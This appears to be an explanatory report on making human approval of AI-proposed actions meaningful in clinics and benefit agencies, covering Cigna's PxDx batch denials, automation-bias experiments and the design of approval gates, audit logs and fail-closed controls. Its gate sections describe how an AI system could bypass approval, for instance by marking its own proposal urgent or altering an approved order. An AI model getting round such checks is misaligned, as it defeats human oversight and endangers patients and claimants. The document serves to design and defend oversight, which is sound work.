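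The ICO accepts that employers use screening software to reduce human labour. It lets them choose between reviewing every candidate properly and automating openly with the legal safeguards. Automating openly is honest with candidates, who can then ask for a human to intervene. A benefit agency has less freedom to automate this way, because a decision to end a benefit based on medical reports uses health data.

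### Bulk sign-off at Cigna

The same problem arises on a larger scale when a reviewer signs many proposals at once. In 2023, ProPublica reported on PxDx, a system at the American health insurer Cigna that needed no modern AI. Cigna kept a list of tests and procedures it accepted for particular illnesses, and software flagged any claim whose procedure did not match the diagnosis. According to former employees, company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign 50.

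Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. If reading a file properly takes five minutes, they could have read at most about 1,200 in that time.

One of the denials concerned a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a physician whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, which the test confirmed. In a letter signed by a medical director, Cigna said the test was not "medically necessary", and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

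Cigna told ProPublica that it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to describe its doctors as rejecting claims without examining them. It also said the reviews happened after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created PxDx, defended the system as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

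Muney's defence would be stronger if the refusals needed no medical judgment. Medicare and Medicaid, the large American public insurance programmes, automatically stop payment on wrongly coded claims, but they do not automatically reject claims on medical grounds. Finding a missing code is clerical work, but deciding whether a patient with bone pain needed a vitamin D test is a clinical judgment, which a doctor cannot make without information about the patient.

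The doctors at Cigna were licensed, had the authority to decide, and performed an affirmative act when they clicked. Their case shows that those conditions achieve little without information, time and attention. Signing in batches was a lesser problem, because a physician who reads 20 files in a morning and then signs them all with one click has still reviewed every case. Signing each one as she finishes it would leave better evidence of that review.

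The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) addressed a state law that allows only licensed clinicians to issue denials on medical grounds. Cigna, which patients had sued, argued that it complied because its doctors could approve or deny the claims. Judge Dale Drozd was not persuaded, reasoning that if the allegations were true, the algorithm was denying the claims, and a doctor who spent 1.2 seconds on each could not even oversee the algorithm.

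A judge at that stage must assume that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so the order does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. The judge allowed some plaintiffs to pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to plan members and competed unfairly, as Courthouse News reported. In its motion, Cigna had called the ProPublica article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. In its later answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

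The case is set for trial on 30 November 2027 under the court's existing schedule. In August 2026, the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) proposed giving them until March 2027 to argue over whether the plaintiffs may represent a wider class of patients. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

### A reviewer who pays for disagreeing

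A reviewer may be technically able to refuse an action but not free to do so. Cigna sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how fast they cleared PxDx cases, according to ProPublica. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) describes the experience of Debby Day, who had worked for the company for nearly 15 years. Day checked files that Cigna nurses had prepared and found errors such as the wrong name, body part or disease. In one case, a newborn needed an epilepsy evaluation, but the nurse had entered the mother as the patient. Day corrected the entry, preventing an almost certain denial.

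By her account, her managers did not want to hear about such mistakes. They put her on a performance improvement plan and, in 2020, warned her that she might lose her job if she did not work faster. People had prepared Day's files, but a physician reviewing an AI system's proposals would face the same pressure if her employer counted only completed cases. She could approve a proposal in a moment, but to refuse it she would have to read the file and write down a reason, so a speed target would penalise disagreement even if no manager intended it to.

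Employers have a legitimate interest in speed, since a slow reviewer keeps other patients waiting. A fairer way to assess reviewers would be to have a second clinician re-examine some of each reviewer's approvals and refusals, and count the mistakes in both. Anyone judging an approval process from outside can also ask what happened to the reviewers who refused most often. If they have all been moved to other work, reviewers have very little real authority to refuse, whatever their job descriptions say.

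Nonalgorithmic reports that the Utah draft would bar hospitals from making the use of an AI tool a condition of employment. This would help clinicians who do not want to use the tool, but those who use it and often reject its proposals need a different kind of protection.

### Approval with edits

Reviewers often agree with part of a proposal. The physician may think the 67-year-old woman needs more amlodipine but prefer 7.5 mg to 10 mg. The physician's edit is good evidence that she considered the case, and her approval covers the version she wrote. The original proposal should lapse so that the clinic cannot carry it out by mistake.

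A reviewer's edit can cause the system to change other things she hasn't seen. Suppose the caseworker changes "end the award" to "reduce the award", and the software then calculates a new monthly amount and rewrites the letter to the claimant. If her earlier click releases both before she has seen them, nobody has approved what the claimant receives. The agency should show her the final version and ask for her approval again.

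A large edit also removes the safeguard of having two separate sources, the AI system and the physician, contribute to the prescription. If the physician replaces amlodipine with a different drug, the choice is hers alone, and the system's checks on the original proposal may not apply to it. The clinic should put such an edit through the checks it uses for any new prescription, including allergy and interaction warnings.

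### Standing protocols

A physician might write a standing protocol that lets the system raise amlodipine from 5 mg to 10 mg, once, for patients under 75 who have no history of falls and whose upper reading averages between 140 and 160 over two weeks. The woman with an average of 152/90 would qualify and could have the new dose the same day.

Hospitals have long used written protocols that let nurses act without calling a doctor each time. But a nurse can notice that a patient looks unwell and decide against following the protocol. Software applies only the exclusions that somebody thought to write down. If the woman's ankles swelled on a higher dose years ago, a physician reading her notes might hesitate, but the protocol above would allow the increase.

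Under the eight conditions, a standing protocol does not validly authorise an individual dose change. Its author has the authority and competence to sign it but has never considered the particular patient. Similarly, the Utah draft places a system in the directive class if it acts under a written protocol before any provider reviews the action, and such a system would need an agreement with the state. A standing protocol is an alternative to requiring human authorisation of each action, and a clinic that adopts one should defend it on that basis.

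UK law may treat a protocol with fixed thresholds differently. It might fall under the ICO's exception for software that only applies a person's rule, in which case the physician who wrote the rule made the decision. But if the AI system estimates from the woman's whole record whether she is a suitable candidate, it is evaluating her, and the physician's earlier signature does not count as meaningful involvement. The boundary is uncertain because a dose change is much more serious than the ICO's example of payment cards.

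Since nobody will examine each case, a protocol has to be narrower than a reviewer's ordinary authority. It should name its author, specify which patients it covers and the largest change it permits, list the conditions under which a case goes back to a physician, and expire on a set date. Protocols suit small, frequent changes whose effects the clinic can monitor, but not decisions such as ending a disability benefit, where the important facts differ between claimants and a claimant may lose their home before anybody notices a mistake.

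### When to require two approvals

For a few actions, one valid approval may not be enough. The EU AI Act, for example, requires two people to separately verify a biometric match. A single reviewer might miss a false face match because the software searches its database for the most similar face. When it is wrong, it tends to pick somebody who looks very like the person in the image. Missing the error may lead to the arrest of an innocent person.

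The value of a second reviewer depends on how many of the first reviewer's mistakes she catches:

**combined catch rate = c₁ + (1 − c₁) × c₂**

Here *c₁* is the share of wrong proposals that the first reviewer stops, and *c₂* is the share of the remaining wrong proposals that the second reviewer stops. If each is 50%, the two reviewers together stop 75% of wrong proposals. In the benefit agency example, with 50 wrong proposals a year, the second caseworker would prevent about 12 more wrongful terminations.

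Suppose the second caseworker sees that a colleague has already approved. She may reasonably assume that the colleague read the file, and look less closely. If she catches only 10% of what the colleague missed, the combined rate is 55%, and her review prevents two or three wrongful terminations a year. The first caseworker may also relax because somebody else will check. If her own rate falls to 40%, together they catch 46%, which is worse than one careful reviewer alone. These figures are invented, and the real effect will vary between workplaces, but they show why the word "separately" in the AI Act matters.

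Two reviewers who read the same summary are not fully independent, even if the second cannot see the first's answer. If the summary is misleading, both may reach the same wrong conclusion. A second reviewer is more useful if they start from the original medical report or have different expertise. For example, a pharmacist checking a physician's approval of a new dose may notice an interaction that another physician would also have missed.

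Two approvals also take longer to obtain. If two reviewers each independently answer within a day 80% of the time, both do so only 64% of the time. The delay does little harm when the proposed action is to end a benefit, since the man's payments continue in the meantime, but it could be dangerous for an urgent change of treatment. A second approval is therefore best kept for actions that are severe, hard to reverse and able to wait.

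### Can anyone check an approval from outside?

A sceptic might accept all of these conditions and still think them useless, because an approval leaves the same entry in the database whether or not the reviewer paid attention. If the agency starts measuring how long a file stays open, a reviewer can leave it open without reading it.

This objection is much weaker for some conditions than for others. An auditor can check from documents who approved a proposal, what authority and training she had, which evidence was available to her, and whether she approved before the payment stopped. Time, attention and freedom are harder to check, because records can show that they were lacking but not that they were sufficient. An average of 1.2 seconds per file rules out any real reading of most files, but an average of five minutes does not prove that anybody read them. Similarly, a reviewer who never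 opened the medical report cannot have considered it, but opening it does not prove that she did. A record of 900 approvals without a change is ambiguous, like any high rate of agreement, but it becomes more informative if colleagues with similar cases change one in twenty.

A court has already relied on such evidence against the people affected. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produced a separate letter, and that no such letters existed for three of the plaintiffs. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often concealed its use of the system but had no evidence. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California therefore accepted that PxDx had not reviewed those three people's claims, and dismissed the parts of their case that depended on its having done so. A weakness remains, because the records belonged to Cigna and outsiders can check only what an organisation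 has kept and is willing, or obliged, to disclose.

Without good records, the parties may disagree even about whether a human took part. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber almost €825 million over automated decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, the Dutch authority found no human intervention at all in some permanent deactivations of drivers with low ratings. Uber replied that it had never automated permanent deactivations, according to a report carried by Euronext. A record of who examined each driver's case, and when, would largely settle the question.

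Organisations' own descriptions of their oversight are weak evidence that an approval is valid. In a government survey cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported no oversight. The employers in the recruitment study would probably have given similar answers, but the regulator found that they could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores. The ICO's draft guidance therefore tells organisations to record how a human was involved in each decision.

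Records of review are most informative when reviewers have no reason to change their behaviour to make the records look good. If the agency disables the "approve" button for two minutes, a caseworker who waits without reading the report produces the same record as one who reads it, and the agency loses the very short times that would have exposed the lack of reading. It would learn more by leaving the button active, recording the times, and looking into any reviewer who regularly approves twelve-page reports in ten seconds.

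## Building a gate that blocks the action until approval

Human approval protects people only if the software cannot carry out the action without it. Writing about AI systems that write software, Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection and still leave the action possible, from an effective gate, which changes what can happen next. The clinic or agency therefore has to decide which steps its software may take after each decision, and build the software to prevent any others.

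### Seven states

Engineers describe such a system as a state machine, a list of the states a proposal can be in and the permitted moves between them. In the table, the execution service is a separate program that has permission to write prescriptions or stop payments.

| Move | Who or what can make it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed to pending | Gate software | The proposal is complete and the gate has stored a fixed copy |
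| Proposed to cancelled | AI system or gate software | The AI system withdraws it, or a required detail is missing |
| Pending to approved | Reviewer | She accepts the proposal |
| Pending to refused | Reviewer | She rejects it |
| Pending to expired | Gate software | The time for review runs out, or a relevant fact changes |
| Pending to cancelled | AI system or reviewer | The AI system withdraws it, or the reviewer replaces it with her own version |
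| Approved to executed | Execution service | Every final check passes |
| Approved to expired | Gate software | The approval runs out, or a relevant fact changes |
| Approved to cancelled | Reviewer or execution service | She withdraws her approval, or the receiving system rejects the order |

Refused, expired, executed and cancelled are final states. If the AI system still recommends a higher dose the next day, it has to create a new proposal with a new number, and the earlier refusal stays on record.

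The table implements hold on silence because no row leads from pending to executed and the AI system cannot move a proposal to approved. Proceed on silence would require one more row, allowing the gate software to execute a pending proposal when the veto window closed.

### Fixing the proposal

Suppose the 67-year-old woman also takes lisinopril, another blood pressure drug, and the AI system proposes raising the dose from 10 mg to 20 mg a day. Lisinopril can raise blood potassium, and too much potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, so the right dose depends on a recent blood test.

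Before the proposal reaches the physician, the gate stores an exact copy of it. The copy lists the patient, the drug, both doses, the start date, the order to be replaced, and the facts behind the proposal, including the latest potassium result. The software then computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one character of the copy changes.

The gate can apply rules that reject an incomplete proposal at this point. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) includes such rules for health records. A medication order must specify the drug with a standard code and normally include dosing instructions. Other rules check for duplicates and unauthorised backdating.

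The gate needs a fixed copy of the order because a language model may not produce the same order twice. If the AI system rewrote the order after approval, the pharmacy might receive an order for 40 mg when the physician had approved 20 mg. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the software saves a fixed copy of the complete request, suspends the request, and resumes from that copy once somebody approves. The AI system can do other work in the meantime, and it receives the reviewer's reasons if she refuses.

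A command that exactly matches what was approved may still have effects that nobody approved. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an approved invoice change that also causes the database to add a notification. In a clinic, replacing the old lisinopril order might automatically cancel a follow-up blood test attached to it.

The EffectMatch system makes the change provisionally, lists everything that changed, and compares the list with the approved result. If the two differ, it undoes the whole change. Its developers introduced errors into 12 business tasks, and EffectMatch rejected all 117 wrong outcomes while keeping all 36 correct ones from the runs without errors. A simpler safeguard, which undid a change only when the software reported an error, let all 117 through. EffectMatch can undo a change only while it is still provisional. Once an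 order has gone to an outside pharmacy, the clinic can only compare the results afterwards and telephone if something is wrong.

### Keeping execution rights away from the AI system

The AI system submits proposals, and only the execution service has the login needed to carry them out. *Insuring Every Action* (2026) describes one such design, in which the model never receives credentials for the database or payment system, and the execution service acts only on a signed token that identifies the exact action and has an expiry time.

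The AI system's login must not be able to approve proposals either. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets this rule for high-risk actions. A clinic might run the AI system under the physician's own login because it already has access to the right records, but the gate could not then distinguish her approvals from the AI system's actions.

Some designs separate the roles but give part of the review to software. *Beyond Autonomy* (Pan and Hou, 2026) describes a business platform where one AI model proposes an action, another may review it, and a separate program executes it. A person must confirm steps that the software rates as medium or high risk. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) gives a prescribing example in which the AI system must collect three signed confirmations, from the patient record, a drug interaction service and a licence check. Each confirmation applies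 to one request.

These checks could remove bad proposals before the physician spends time on them, but none of them is a human authorisation. The survey *Evaluating Medical LLMs by Levels of Autonomy* (2025) limits supervised medical agents to drafting and queuing orders, which a clinician independently reviews before execution.

### One approval, one execution

When the physician approves, the gate creates an approval that contains the proposal's hash, her identity, the time and an expiry time. The execution service computes the hash of the order it is about to send and stops if it differs from the hash in the approval. If they match, the service marks the approval as used and then sends the order.

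If the service sent the order first and crashed before marking the approval as used, it might send a second order after restarting. When the approval is marked first, the worst result of a crash is not knowing whether the order went out, which a person can check with the pharmacy. EffectMatch also marks the approval first, so it stays used after a crash.

Single-use confirmations can be inconvenient. In a case from *NOMOS* (2026), a customer confirmed a booking, the first attempt failed because of a data-format error, and the AI agent tried again without asking. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation, and the agent passed the customer to a human. *NOMOS* defends the block, arguing that a silent retry can drift far from what the user last approved.

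A clinic can avoid some of these interruptions by giving each order its own number. Zhu and colleagues propose that a server that receives the same number twice should return the earlier result and not act again. The execution service could then safely resend an identical order after a network fault, but a changed order would need a new approval. In *Faramesh*, Fatmi (2026) tested a similar safeguard in a control system for AI agents by sending a million copies of one request, and none caused a second execution.

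### Expiry and a fresh check of the facts

An approval should last long enough for the pharmacy to process the order, but expire before the physician's reasons are likely to be out of date. In this example, an approval lasts four hours and the clinic sends its orders to the pharmacy at 09:30. Potassium values are in millimoles per litre, and the normal range ends a little above 5.

| Time | Event | State of the proposal |
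|---|---|---|
| 08:45 | The AI system proposes 20 mg in place of 10 mg, citing last week's potassium of 4.6 | Proposed |
| 08:46 | The gate stores the fixed copy and adds it to the physician's queue | Pending |
| 09:00 | The physician approves, and the approval is good until 13:00 | Approved |
| 09:20 | The laboratory posts a new potassium of 5.8, and the gate ends the approval | Expired |
| 09:30 | The execution service finds no current approval and sends nothing | Expired |

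The physician's decision was reasonable at 09:00. At 09:30 the order still matches its hash and the four-hour limit has not passed, so only a check of the facts can stop it. The execution service should repeat that check at 09:30 even if the gate listens for new results, in case the laboratory's message never arrived.

The woman stays on 10 mg, but a potassium of 5.8 may mean that even this dose is too high, so the gate should alert a clinician immediately, not just leave an expired proposal at the bottom of a list.

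Someone has to decide which facts the gate checks. Zhu and colleagues describe an optional safeguard that takes a minimal snapshot of the relevant record, compares it with the current record at execution, and requires a new approval if they differ. If the snapshot covered only the prescription, the potassium result would not trigger a new approval. *Insuring Every Action* uses a hash of the facts read for the proposal, which would miss the potassium result if the AI system had never looked it up. It is safer for a pharmacist to list the facts to check for each drug. For lisinopril, the list would include potassium, kidney function, blood pressure and the patient's other medicines.

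The list can also be too long or too strict. If a new telephone number or a potassium of 4.7 instead of 4.6 cancelled the approval, the physician would have to approve many orders twice and might stop reading them the second time. The clinic could let an approval stand when the new potassium is below 5.0, but that limit is a clinical decision and a named clinician should be responsible for it. Software cannot apply a numerical limit to a new free-text note, so a note about the patient's symptoms should send the proposal back to the physician.

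When a human approves an action in Fatmi's design, the gate adds the approval to the facts, evaluates the action again under the current rules, and releases it only if it passes. A new result or a changed rule can therefore block an order that a physician has approved.

A result could still arrive between the last check and the sending of the order. EffectMatch closes this gap in a database by locking the relevant tables until the change is complete. A clinic cannot stop its laboratory from posting results, so it should keep the gap short and alert the pharmacy if an important result arrives just afterwards.

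### The log

The log must let an investigator trace one proposal from start to finish. OpenPort, the specification by Zhu and colleagues, records which credential made the request, who approved it, the outcome and a reason code. Every execution must point to exactly one proposal, so an order without a proposal is easy to find. The log should include refusals, expiries and failed checks as well as approvals.

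Fatmi's log also records the version of the rules and a hash of the facts at the time of each decision. Each entry includes the hash of the previous one, which exposes later alterations. The log records only decisions, so it could show that an order had permission but not that the pharmacy dispensed it. A clinic needs records of both decisions and the actions carried out, linked by the proposal number. Zhu and colleagues advise against copying full requests into the log, so the clinic can keep the clinical details in the patient's record, where access is already restricted.

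### When a component fails

Any part of the gate can crash or lose its connection. When that happens, a gate that fails closed blocks the action, while one that fails open lets it go ahead.

Current designs include both systems that fail open and systems that fail closed. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes automatic checks that deliberately fail open. If a check on an AI agent's action crashes, the software records the error and lets the action proceed, so that faulty checks do not block legitimate work. That may suit a low-risk task, but at an authorisation gate a crash would let the action proceed as if a physician had approved it. Faramesh fails closed, and it denied or deferred the action in all 200 of Fatmi's trials with a timeout or an emergency shutdown.

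A gate that fails open is harder to notice in testing than one that fails closed. Suppose a tester disconnects the service that supplies potassium results and then submits an approved lisinopril order for an invented patient. If the gate fails closed, the order stays where it is, an error appears and the queue grows. If it fails open, the order reaches the test pharmacy as usual and nothing looks wrong. The tester therefore has to search the pharmacy's records for orders that skipped a check, and repeat the test for each component.

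A gate can also block the steps needed to satisfy it. While turning a retailer's written policy into rules, *NOMOS* found a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had proved their identity, including the tools for looking up that identity. The same pattern occurred in 4 of 53 candidate rules. A clinic would make this mistake if its gate required a recent potassium result before every action, including ordering the potassium test.

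When the gate fails closed, it should stop only the AI system's proposals. The woman's existing prescription must continue, and her physician must still be able to prescribe as usual. Staff also need an alarm, because a gate that blocks every proposal without alerting them could delay an urgent dose reduction.

### What published designs do when nobody answers

Three of these designs keep the action blocked if nobody responds, but they differ in how the wait ends. In OpenPort, a proposal stays a draft until an operator approves or rejects it, and there is no expired state. Pan and Hou's platform saves the waiting task so that it survives a restart and stays pending until a person confirms it. In Faramesh, the wait can time out, and the action is then denied by default.

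An unlimited wait is unsuitable for prescribing, because a physician back from two weeks' leave could approve a dose based on old readings. Letting the proposal expire prevents that, but the patient may miss a change she needs unless somebody learns that it has expired. *Insuring Every Action* offers more options when the facts have changed since the system priced an action's risk, letting the software price the action again, fall back to a safe default chosen earlier, or escalate. For the woman, the safe default would usually be her current dose.

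OpenPort also lets an operator turn on automatic execution of listed actions for a limited time, which resembles a standing protocol. When the time runs out, new requests become drafts again.

The tests of these designs mostly examined the software. Fatmi's results come from an automated benchmark on one computer. For EffectMatch, the researchers wrote the approved outcomes for the 12 business tasks in advance and used saved results from correct runs in a larger test of 206 tasks. The tests therefore provide good evidence that the software can enforce an approval, but no evidence about whether a busy physician would approve the right actions.

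Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a robot control layer entirely in simulation. The layer stopped 96.2% of unauthorised actions over 1,000 randomised trials, which would be far too low a rate for a prescription gate. Pan and Hou's platform is in daily use, but their main figures, such as an 88.9% task success rate, do not measure how well people judged the actions they confirmed.

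Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) come closer to studying the human side in *Magentic-UI*, a research prototype that asks a user to accept a plan and then to approve high-stakes actions separately. They tested it with simulated users and ran qualitative studies with real ones. Accepting a plan is a much weaker commitment than approving an action. For example, a physician who accepts a plan to "improve blood pressure control" has not approved prescribing 20 mg of lisinopril.

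### The approval screen

The reviewer can approve only what the screen shows her, so the gate should build the screen from the same fixed copy that the execution service will use. The screen should contain at least five things, shown here with invented details for both cases.

| On the screen | Lisinopril | Disability benefit |
|---|---|---|
| The action | 20 mg once a day in place of 10 mg, from tomorrow | End the award from 1 March |
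| The reasons | Home readings average 152/90 over two weeks | A medical report mentions "improved mobility" |
| The evidence against | No readings on 4 of the 14 days, and dizziness reported last month | The same report says he cannot sit for more than 20 minutes |
| What changes for the person | She takes twice the dose and needs another blood test | He loses the monthly payment that covers his rent |
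| How to undo it | Return to 10 mg, though this will not repair an injury from a fall | Reinstate the award and pay arrears, though he may already have lost his home |

Evidence against the proposal is the hardest part to produce, because a list written by the AI system may repeat the system's mistakes. The gate can take some of it directly from the records, including missing readings, past side effects and results outside the normal range. The gate should also link to the original report.

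The line about undoing the action should cover harm to the person as well as the database entry.

The screen should also present the whole change as one decision. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most of the 15 systems in production show approval prompts for single commands or calls. If the physician got separate prompts for stopping the old order and starting the new one, and approved only the first, the woman could be left with no lisinopril.

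Finally, the screen needs the expiry time and buttons to approve, change or refuse the proposal. Refusing should take no more steps than approving.

### Acting at once in an emergency

Suppose the woman's potassium later measures 6.8 and her heartbeat is irregular. Her physician has to stop the lisinopril and start treatment immediately, without waiting for a proposal to pass through the queue. Hospitals often call an emergency route that bypasses the queue "break-glass" access.

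The physician logs in under her own name, writes the order and marks it as an emergency. The prescribing system still shows any allergy warning, but it sends the order at once and records it with her name and the time. She adds her reasons afterwards, perhaps by the end of the shift, and a second clinician reads them. The gate cancels any open proposal that the emergency has made out of date. This route must not depend on the gate's components, because an emergency may happen while the gate is down.

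The emergency path has to start with a human because otherwise the AI system could avoid approval by classifying its own proposal as urgent. That classification might be wrong for the same reason as the proposal. If the system misread a result of 4.8 as 6.8, it would propose a drastic treatment and skip the review that could have caught the error. The system may page a physician, show her the result and draft an order, but she has to decide whether there is an emergency and issue any order herself.

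One objection to requiring approval is that some dangers develop too quickly for anyone to respond. Some insulin pumps, for example, automatically stop delivering insulin when the patient's blood sugar falls too low. A clinician has approved that response in advance for a particular patient, within narrow limits, so it works as a standing protocol. A clinic that needs an equally fast response from an AI system should write and test such a protocol beforehand.

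A benefit agency needs an emergency path mainly to help claimants. If the man's payment has stopped by mistake and his landlord is about to evict him, a caseworker should be able to restore it the same day and record the reasons later. Ending an award is rarely too urgent to wait for review, so the agency can leave terminations out of the emergency path.

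## How often reviewers catch a wrong proposal, and how to help them

However well the software enforces a gate, it will carry out any wrong proposal that a reviewer approves. The protection therefore depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong proposals that reviewers stop. In experiments, doctors have caught from a third to more than four fifths of the errors they were shown.

### Intensive care doctors at Imperial College London

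The most encouraging result comes from a simulated hospital ward. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) gave each of 38 intensive care doctors six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The patients were mannequins in a room with a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each patient, the doctor had to set the next hour's dose of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

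The doctor examined the patient and chose both doses before seeing the AI system's recommendation. She could then change her doses or ask for a senior colleague's opinion. Finally, the researchers asked whether she would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. This resembles a veto under proceed on silence, except that the doctor always had to answer.

Of the 228 trials, 76 had an unsafe recommendation and 152 a safe one. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. In 92% of the trials with an unsafe recommendation, they either stopped it or asked for a senior opinion. Asking for a senior opinion protects patients only if the senior colleague then rejects the recommendation, which the researchers thought likely but did not test.

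Doctors with less than five years in intensive care stopped slightly fewer unsafe recommendations than their seniors (79% against 83%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The less experienced doctors asked for a second opinion much more often, 70% of the time against 28%. As a result, the two groups stopped or escalated almost the same share of unsafe recommendations.

Eye-tracking glasses gave usable data for half the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI system's screen 37% more often when its recommendation was unsafe, but they did not look more at its explanations or go back to the chart and monitor. They may have recognised a bad dose mainly because it was so far from the one they had just chosen. In one unsafe case per doctor, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors gave in and let an unsafe recommendation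 go ahead.

The doctors may have stopped so many safe recommendations because their own first choices of dose varied widely, even when they had identical information about a patient. A reasonable recommendation could therefore look wrong to a doctor who would have chosen a different dose.

Several features of the experiment probably raised the catch rate. The researchers invented the AI system's advice and made the unsafe doses extreme, which they acknowledge could exaggerate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. The doctors had no time pressure, with about seven minutes planned for each patient. They knew that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively on new patients. The question about stopping an automatic treatment was hypothetical, so a doctor who said yes did not have to actually stop one.

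### The same figures when errors are rare

A third of the recommendations in the simulation were unsafe, but a clinic would not keep using a system that was wrong so often. Suppose instead that an AI system makes 1,000 proposals, of which 50 are unsafe, and that reviewers perform exactly as the Imperial doctors did. On average, this would happen:

| | Stopped | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
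| Unsafe proposals | 41.5 | 8.5 | 50 |
| Safe proposals | 275.5 | 674.5 | 950 |
| All proposals | 317 | 683 | 1,000 |

The review reduces the number of unsafe actions from 50 to eight or nine, but it also stops about 275 safe proposals, so only 13% of the stops are warranted. In the simulation, about 59% were warranted because a larger proportion of the proposals were unsafe. The doctors' judgment is the same in both calculations.

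This could gradually make reviewers worse. A physician who learns that seven in eight of her refusals were unnecessary may start to refuse less, and a manager who sees the same figure may press her to. But the figure is high mainly because errors are rare, so it is a poor measure of her skill.

Stopping correct proposals also has a cost. The earlier benefit agency example assumed that caseworkers stopped 4% of correct proposals and caught half of the wrong ones. If they performed like the Imperial doctors, they would prevent £332 of harm per proposal, but the agency would pay out £413 per proposal in benefits that should have ended. By that measure the gate would lose money despite an excellent catch rate, although the £413 would go to claimants.

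A clinic would lose less by sending the 317 stopped proposals to a second clinician, who releases the good ones, than by telling its reviewers to refuse less. The other 683 then don't need a second review, and a patient who needs a higher dose is less likely to go without it because of one physician's preference.

### Mammograms, diagnoses and patient messages

Reviewers in other experiments did much worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product was suggesting the ratings, but the researchers had written the suggestions. They made the first ten correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

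Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists coped considerably better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%. The size of the effect in real screening is uncertain, because the readings had no consequences for any patient and the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of products in clinical use.

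Sánchez also describes an experiment with ten British breast-screening readers that tested the opposite kind of mistake, where the software failed to mark a cancer. The readers found a median of 71% of these cancers when working alone, but only 39% with the software's prompts. An authorisation gate does not protect against such omissions. If the AI system never proposes stopping a drug that is harming a patient, the reviewer has nothing to review.

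Training in the use of AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional suggestions from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases.

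Physicians who received only sound suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received some faulty ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who did was probably larger. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, as Sánchez points out, so the course may still have helped.

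The experiment closest to routine clinic work is a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, which PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore-Washington area read 18 patient messages, each with a reply drafted by AI, and edited the replies before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of these, and for each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 missed the problem. Only one physician corrected all four. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that some of the errors could have seriously endangered a patient. 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy.

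If reviewers caught only a third of the 50 unsafe proposals in the example above, about 33 would reach patients, compared with eight or nine at the Imperial rate. That catch rate is also just below the 34% needed for the benefit agency's gate to break even in the earlier calculation.

### Why the results differ

The experiments measured different things, so their percentages are only roughly comparable. They also presented reviewers with very different tasks.

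| Task | Share of advice that was wrong | Kind of error | Reviewer decided first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis doses | 1 in 3 | Extreme overdose or underdose | Yes |
| Mammogram ratings | 3 in 10 | Wrong category on a scale | No |
| Written diagnoses | 1 in 2, for the group given errors | Faulty clinical reasoning | Not required |
| Replies to patients | 4 in 18 | False statement or harmful omission | No |

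The Imperial doctors could easily compare the recommendation with the dose they had each just written down, and the unsafe recommendation was often far from it. A physician editing a drafted reply has no such number, so to notice that a fluent and friendly message omits a warning, she has to work out independently what it should have contained. That is most of the work the draft was supposed to save.

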